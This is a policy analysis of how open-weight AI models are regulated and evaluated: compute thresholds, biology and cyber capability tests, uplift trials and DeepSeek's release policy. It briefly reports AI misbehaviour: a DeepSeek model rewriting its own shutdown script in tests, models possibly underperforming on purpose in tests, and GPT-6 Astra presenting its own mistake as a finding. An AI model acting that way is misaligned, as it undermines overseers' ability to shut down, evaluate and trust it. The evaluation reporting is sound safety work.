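At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a modifier could spend about $9 million modifying Llama 3.1 405B or $700,000 modifying Kimi K2 without becoming a provider under the European rules. Most fine-tuning costs far less. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed limit instead. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new covered model. That is more than twice the European limit for Llama 3.1 405B.

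These rules sensibly exempt people who make small changes from a provider's duties. They would also exempt someone who removed a model's refusals, because that can take much less than a third of the model's training compute, although criminal law and other rules could still apply. Only the original provider's risk assessment could cover such a modification, and only if the original model had crossed the threshold or the Commission had designated it.

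### The dispute over updating 10²⁵

The European threshold appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. In April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, despite calls from experts and EU governments, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, amended the AI Act to postpone duties for high-risk systems, ban certain sexual images and simplify paperwork for smaller companies, none of which concerns the compute threshold.

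Bertuzzi calls the threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023, and reports that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. The Commission's research arm had already published six reports on general-purpose models in October 2025, including one on compute thresholds and another on a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Updating the threshold often would keep it current, but companies plan large training runs far ahead and want to know which rules will apply.

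It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as those models improve, or the category will come to include ordinary models. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models appear. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so a threshold meant to catch that capability should fall.

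For open weights, the second argument seems stronger. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to focus on the most advanced models, but raising the threshold to do so would also remove duties from open-weight developers whose models are no safer than before.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning or other major modifications by the developer. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

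All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and consider those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. They must summarize the assessments in their transparency reports. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

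SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights triggers the same report as launching a hosted model. The incident rules fit open-weight models less well. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but an open-weight model's license usually authorizes both access and modification. Harm from a catastrophic risk still counts as an incident, but the developer may never learn which model the attacker used.

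The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and $500 million revenue test. They also removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments, the part of the bill that would have mattered most for open weights. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

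Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The New York and California laws place duties only on developers, whereas California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered computing providers and auditors. Illinois passed SB 315, which is similar to the New York and California laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists what the three states' measures have in common: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

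The 10²⁶ threshold may already exclude important models. Anthropic's McCandlish said a California review had found that the threshold left incidents out of scope. SB 53 requires covered companies to report incidents only for their frontier models, so it would not require them to report an incident caused by a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

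### The export rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule for advanced chips and model weights. The rule would have required companies to get a license before exporting the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open weights were exempt, however much compute was used to train them. US export law generally does not control technology that is already public, and the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

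The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training compute exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Controlling a closed model would have achieved little when foreign buyers could download a better one. One large open release could therefore have freed many closed models from control.

The rule protected closed weights against theft and transfer rather than assessing whether a release was safe. A company could have needed a license to send its weights to one foreign data center, but not to publish the same weights for everyone. The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it.

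Export controls on models returned in a different form the next year. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that had already published a model's weights could not disable the model for everyone.

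### The 10²⁵ proposal in Washington

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations published in June mainly for the US federal government. The framework would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

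Covered developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator. They would also publish a system card, which describes a model's capabilities and the tests it went through, when releasing a model that is materially more capable than their earlier ones, or one that is equally capable but has materially weaker safeguards. The second condition could apply to open weights, because a company that published the weights of a model it had previously only hosted would lose its filters and account bans, which would plausibly count as a weakening of safeguards.

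In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the compute threshold. In an October post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, he argued that rich companies can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, so the rules could protect established companies from competition, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs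 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The EconoTimes article put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

McCandlish's disclosure four days later is a partial answer. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, then 10²⁵ is much closer to the frontier than a factor of a hundred. The framework's financial test better addresses the worry about startups. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is cheap enough that a test of compute alone would cover many small companies, but few startups earn $500 million a year from AI or spend $1 billion on research. If the bill keeps this test, Sacks's objection applies mainly to companies that are already large.

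The financial test makes sense as a limit on paperwork, but it creates a different problem for open weights. The harm that people can do with a set of weights doesn't depend on the publisher's revenue. A small laboratory could release a very capable model and have no duties under the framework.

Safety advocates mostly criticized other parts of the draft. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to include more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The imminence requirement is a particular weakness for open weights, because a developer may publish a model long before anyone misuses it, and blocking the model once the danger is imminent would come too late.

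In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, a rival to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim considers it stronger, partly because Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law on frontier AI. Anthropic promised to revise its bill's wording on state laws. In November, Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that makes federal law a minimum standard, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

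### Which models cross the thresholds

As of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and two with more than 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). These counts include both open-weight models and closed models that anyone can use. Few well-known open-weight models exceed even the lower threshold. The table uses the developers' published figures and the 6ND estimate, which leaves out synthetic data and some later training.

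| Open-weight model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
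| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No |

None of these models is near 10²⁶ FLOP. The two above 10²⁵ are the oldest in the table and the only dense ones. The three newer models are mixtures of experts and needed much less compute. A model with 32 billion active parameters would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 52 trillion training tokens and 10²⁶ after about 520 trillion. A developer can therefore build a model with a trillion total parameters and stay well below both thresholds.

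Whether a newer release crosses a compute threshold often depends on figures that outsiders don't have. The AI Act lets regulators demand the total training compute from a provider, but someone deciding whether to download a model usually has only what the developer chose to publish.

Kumar and Manning also forecast how the counts would grow. They assumed that total computing power for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and that 40 percent of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among larger and smaller models in the proportions they had found for 2017 to 2023.

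One forecast estimates that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals, and the number of models crossing each threshold per year rises throughout the forecast. The forecast draws on a database of notable models, so it may miss smaller ones. Its totals also don't translate directly into the number of models the AI Act covers, since the Act would not apply to, for example, a model offered only in China.

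The forecast for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold now looks high. Anthropic could easily do training runs of that size, but most of its 2026 models used less compute. If other developers also use most of their compute for experiments and serving customers, the 40 percent assumption is too high.

Kumar and Manning examine a threshold set relative to the largest training run so far, which avoids the steady growth in the number of models covered. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number, and nobody would have to amend the law whenever training budgets grew.

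But the regulator would need to know the compute of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret. Developers also could not be sure in advance whether their models would be covered. A relative threshold is also a poor fit for open weights. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and every model in the table would be exempt. If another company then trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷, and an open-weight developer could publish a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without the tests it would have needed before.

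## Scores on dangerous-capability tests

A compute threshold can pick out models for examination, but developers and outside evaluators then have to test what those models can do. Some of the resulting capability scores measure general ability, and others measure a particular dangerous skill, such as solving problems in a virology laboratory. A few studies measure whether people do better with a model's help. These studies come closest to measuring hazard, but they are also the slowest and most expensive.

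### General capability indices

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, as the leading models' scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between them. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It works out which of two benchmarks is harder by comparing the scores of models tested on both, and models rank higher on the index if they do well on the harder benchmarks.

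The index uses the formula of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without data on compute or release dates. It sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90 percent interval. The index can include any model, open or closed, that has at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent.

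Benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Raising a model's expected score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

An index can hide differences that matter for a release. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Under the index's formula, that two-point lead corresponds to at most about 10 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 4 on one like WeirdML. The order also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra leads on an index of mathematics benchmarks with a record 170, but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

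A model with an unremarkable score on a general index could still be very good at one dangerous skill. The index also has no threshold at which models become dangerous. It is better suited to deciding which models need more specific tests.

### Tests of a dangerous skill

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a recent and detailed set of dangerous-capability tests. Beam, Reflection's first release, is an open-weight model with 501.3 billion total parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND estimate of its training compute is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. That estimate excludes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips, which could add a lot.

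Reflection gave the same biology tests to Beam and 12 other open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b. Four of the tests consist of written questions, and each has a reference score based on how human experts did.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
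| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 | Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

On all the tests except World-Class Biology, each question has four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no others:

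accuracy = questions with exactly the right selection ÷ all questions

A question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024, so guessing scores very low. For World-Class Biology, models write free-form answers, which three other models grade by majority vote. Every model took each test three times.

Reflection also tested the models as agents, which can run code and use biology software over many steps. One task was to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could order and join. Beam succeeded in 82.1 percent of its completed attempts and ranked eleventh, while three models succeeded every time. Another task was to get hazardous sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Beam averaged 27.9 percent and again ranked eleventh, while Kimi K3 led with 46.2 percent.

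Beam beat the expert reference on all four question sets, yet Reflection rated its biological risk as "Limited". Under the company's framework, "Limited" means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The rating therefore depended on how Beam compared with other models as well as on its own scores.

### Trials with people

A human uplift trial measures the effect of a model on what people can do. Researchers assign some participants to work with a model and others to work without one, usually with ordinary internet access, and compare the results:

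uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in for the virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

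Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out that models greatly increased or greatly reduced success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, though its interval also included 1 (no effect). People with models did get further on average. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

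A trial using computer-based tasks had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Both trials used leading models from mid-2025, so the age of the models probably doesn't explain the difference.

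In a third study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. One group used an AI model and another used a search engine. A third group used a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model's help were rated equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

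None of these trials was designed around open-weight models, but the laboratory trial is relevant to them. Its participants used models without the safety classifiers that companies normally run alongside them, much as someone would use downloaded weights. The best open-weight models of that summer were also close behind the leading closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

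### The skill that limits attackers

Concluding that a high-scoring model is hazardous requires assuming that the test covers a skill attackers lack, that attackers can get the same performance from the model, and that this performance carries over from the test to real work.

The first premise is weakest for biology. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and Reflection AI used only the 107 of its 279 questions that don't require looking at an image. Someone who answers these questions well may still be unable to keep cells alive. In the laboratory trial, about 95 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, whether or not they had a model. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to do something by hand.

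Attackers also differ in which skills they lack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but are still held back by limited expertise and difficulty with physical execution. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they can do more with the same information. A state program starts from a high level, so it may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more. The paper recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately, and reporting uplift for each type of user.

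A written virology test is therefore better evidence about a group that already has a trained technician and a laboratory than about a lone novice. The premise is easier to defend for cyberattacks, because an attacker does most of the work on a computer and a test can include many of the same steps.

### How elicitation changes a score

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, including the instructions, tools, time and number of attempts they give it. It can change a score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

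Tools have a particularly large effect. In *BioStudyBench* (2026), models tried to reproduce the findings of 25 biomedical studies published after their training data ended, first from memory and then with each study's data and analysis tools.

| Open-weight model | From memory | With data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% |
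| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

The four models score almost the same from memory, but with tools the best scores 25 points higher than the worst. A release decision based on the from-memory scores in the first column would have missed most of what these models can do and the differences between them. Reflection's written biology questions were also a test without tools.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On the task of evading DNA screening, Beam averaged 27.9 percent but scored 51.6 percent when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. By that measure, Beam rose from eleventh place to fifth. An attacker with the weights can try as often as they like but would need a way to recognize the best attempt.

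A limit on turns can also hide a model's ability. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) examined a cybersecurity benchmark on which a model that ran out of turns scored zero for the whole task, even if it had completed parts of it. The study tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models. With enough turns to finish, the two best open-weight models scored at least as high as the two strongest closed ones. Formatting can also lower a score. Some models in Reflection's tests copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and their correct selections would have counted as missing if Reflection hadn't removed it.

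Beam refused 4.9 percent of the World-Class Biology questions. Its accuracy was 37.9 percent on all the questions and 39.8 percent on those it answered. The higher figure is more relevant for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. Further training for a dangerous skill could raise the score more.

The testers in these examples all got too little out of a model, but novices can get even less. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. In the laboratory trial, participants got usable instructions for growing cells but struggled with cloning DNA, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. A test run by specialists can therefore overstate what a novice would achieve with a model, even when it understates what a skilled attacker would achieve.

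### From test questions to real work

Models with similar scores on a capability index can perform differently at real work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports Epoch AI's tests of six models on tasks its employees normally do. The two models in the title roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index. But when graded by hand against the standard for employees, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. No model fully met the standard on any task.

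Close scores on the index don't always hide such a gap. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were two points apart on the index and both averaged 65 percent on the real tasks. But the index didn't indicate which pair would differ on those tasks.

Those percentages are shares of a checklist, and the missing items can ruin the result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A human researcher could have spotted and fixed the mistake, and the rest of the work might still have saved time. A flawed plan for a harmful project would probably also help an expert more than a novice who can't see the flaw.

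When AI models fail at real work, the reassurance is only temporary. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web applications, to a standard a paying client would accept. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The laboratory trial tested models now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026.

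The trials show that a large gain in answering questions can come with a small or uncertain gain in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing estimates from such different designs, so the ratio of 4.16 to 1.4 should not be taken to mean that computer-based tests exaggerate uplift threefold.

### Saturation and measurement error

A test can stop being useful for release decisions long before any model gets a perfect score. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48.3 and 61 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, above the expert reference of 31 percent. A threshold at expert level would have flagged all of them, including gpt-oss-120b from August 2025. A regulator could choose a higher threshold, but nobody has shown which score above expert level corresponds to a real increase in danger.

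A higher threshold would also run into measurement error. On this test, Beam scored 61 percent, GLM-5.2 scored 60.7, and Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max each scored 60. The usual estimate of the error that comes from having a limited number of questions is:

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Beam, the formula gives √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. A different set of 100 similar questions could easily have produced a score anywhere from 51 to 71 percent. Comparisons between models that answered the same questions are somewhat more precise, but a threshold of 60.5 percent would still have separated these five models mostly by luck.

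Repeating the test doesn't remove this error, because the questions stay the same. Halving the error would take four times as many questions, and experts have to write and check each one. Agent tests are often much smaller. Reflection's DNA tasks used ten sequences each, so one sequence is worth 10 points. Results can also vary between runs. MiMo V2.6 Pro's score on *BioStudyBench* had a standard deviation of 12.9 points across three repeats of the same tasks.

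A regulator can allow for the error by requiring a margin, but this causes more false alarms. On a 100-question test, a model would need to score about 52 percent or less for its developer to be 95 percent confident that its true score was below 60 percent.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence

If a model designs a working set of DNA fragments in a test, it has the skill to do so, unless it had seen the answer in training. Failing the test doesn't show that it lacks the skill, because it may have refused, run out of turns, lacked a tool or deliberately underperformed. People who download the model will also have years to find better ways of getting it to do the task.

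In an invented example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test with weak elicitation flags 8 of them and 8 of the 80 harmless models. Half of the 16 flagged models are dangerous, so a high score raises the probability of danger from 20 to 50 percent. Of the 84 models with low scores, 12 are dangerous, so a low score reduces the probability only to 14 percent. If better elicitation allowed the test to catch 18 of the 20 dangerous models, a low score would reduce the probability to about 3 percent.

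The harder testers try to elicit a dangerous capability, the more convincing a low score is. A developer that cites a low score to justify a release should publish the tools, turn limits, number of attempts and refusal rate with it. A model that fails by a wide margin after serious elicitation is a much better candidate for release than one that falls just short in a single attempt.

The same caution applies to uplift trials that find no significant effect. The laboratory trial's main result was compatible with models making people more than twice as likely to succeed. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers decide before a trial how large an effect would count as material, so that the results can't influence the decision.

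A high score shows that the model has a skill, but whether that skill makes attacks more likely depends on the other premises. Such a score justifies concern and further testing more clearly than it justifies a ban on release.

### Who can run the tests, and when

Running a set of written questions is fairly cheap. Reflection's four sets contain 503 questions, so three rounds produce 1,509 answers per model. If every answer used the full 65,536-token limit, the total would be about 99 million tokens, or around $300 at an assumed $3 per million. Writing the questions and measuring expert performance on them costs far more. Specialists spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question for the expert baselines that Zhang and colleagues used. Some of the questions are also private, so a developer needs the cooperation of the organization that holds them.

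Human trials require much more time and money. If all 153 participants in the laboratory trial had attended every session, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in total. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour would cost almost half a million dollars, before staff, equipment and materials. According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier work by RAND found that researchers running such trials also struggle to recruit suitable participants, create realistic conditions and include enough people to detect an effect. A large company can afford these trials, but a small laboratory that releases open weights usually can't afford one for every model.

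Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer cannot undo the release. Before release, only the developer and the evaluators it invites have access. Reflection, for example, had the security company Irregular independently evaluate Beam's cyber skills.

All these tests also come late in development, because a model's abilities keep changing until training ends. Developers can test unfinished versions, but those scores may understate the finished model's abilities. Reflection AI found that Beam kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. Developers know the training compute earlier, so they can use it to reserve time with evaluators.

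Uplift trials may be too slow to fit between the end of training and a release. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the closed models. With a gap that short, an open-weight model could match the closed models tested in a trial before the results came out.

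## Capability compared with models already available

Nobody knows which score on a biology or hacking test means a model is too dangerous to release, so some developers instead compare a new model with the models people can already use. If anyone can download an equally capable model today, publishing one more should add little risk.

A developer can express the comparison as two numbers for each type of risk:

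open-weight gap = candidate's score − best score of any model people can download

frontier gap = candidate's score − best score of any model people can use through a controlled service

In a controlled service, the company hosts the model itself. A positive open-weight gap means the release would make a new level of ability available for download. A positive frontier gap means the candidate outperforms the best closed models available.

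Reflection AI's biology scores for Beam show how much a comparison with other open models can depend on the test. Beam was 10.8 points behind the best other open-weight model on routine laboratory knowledge, 10 points behind on advanced research problems and 4.4 points behind on virology. On laboratory work with dangerous pathogens it was 0.3 points ahead, which is far less than the measurement error. A developer would have to decide whether a lead that small on one test means that Beam matches the best open models in biology.

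Using the highest score among many models as the reference also tends to set it too high. If 12 models all had a true score of 60 and independent errors of 5 points, the highest measured score would average about 68. A candidate with a true score of 65 would then look weaker than the strongest open model, although it is 5 points stronger. Models that answer the same questions share some of the error, so the bias should be smaller in practice.

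### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek, a leading developer of open-weight models, based its release rules on both gaps. It published a 12-page summary of the policy on December 3, 2026. The summary was gone from the company's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), though readers had saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy or only the summary.

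DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights. It approves hosted and downloadable versions separately, so a model on its website does not automatically qualify for an open release. Its policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

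DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest models people can currently download and with the leading models behind controlled interfaces. It then assigns one of three levels for each type of risk.

| Level | Candidate's position | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
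| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and committee approval |

If a model were L1 for biological weapons and L3 for cyberattacks, the L3 conditions would apply to its release. DeepSeek does not use overall rankings to set the levels, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek will not accept. They follow a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four types of risk, and each depends on where people would use the model, who poses the threat and which capability would enable the harm. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after release. At L3, the analysis must show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin, which DeepSeek must record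 internally.

Evaluators ask what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. A harmless tendency offers little reassurance when a model's weights are open, because users can change it with further training.

DeepSeek also tests every open-weight candidate without the filters it runs on its own servers. In an outside evaluation, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the filters and 12 percent with them. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek commissioned the evaluation. A developer that tested only the hosted version would therefore underestimate how often the downloaded one misbehaves.

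DeepSeek's ethics committee, which approves L2 and L3 releases, has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the people who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

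The L3 rule is hard to check from outside. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin. Its model cards will list the risks it evaluated, summarize the results and give reasons for the release. Readers may be able to spot a careless decision from these, but they would have to trust the company about how wide the margin is. 刘 questions whether companies will follow such rules when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

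### References that move

A candidate's level can change while the model stays the same. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. If DeepSeek's rules had applied then, a candidate slightly weaker than Kimi K3 but stronger than every earlier open model would have fallen from L2 to L1 on July 27. A new closed model can similarly move a candidate from L3 to L2.

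The two references are also fairly close together. Commey reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's internal tests from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. A developer that got half a year ahead of other open-weight developers could therefore go straight to L3.

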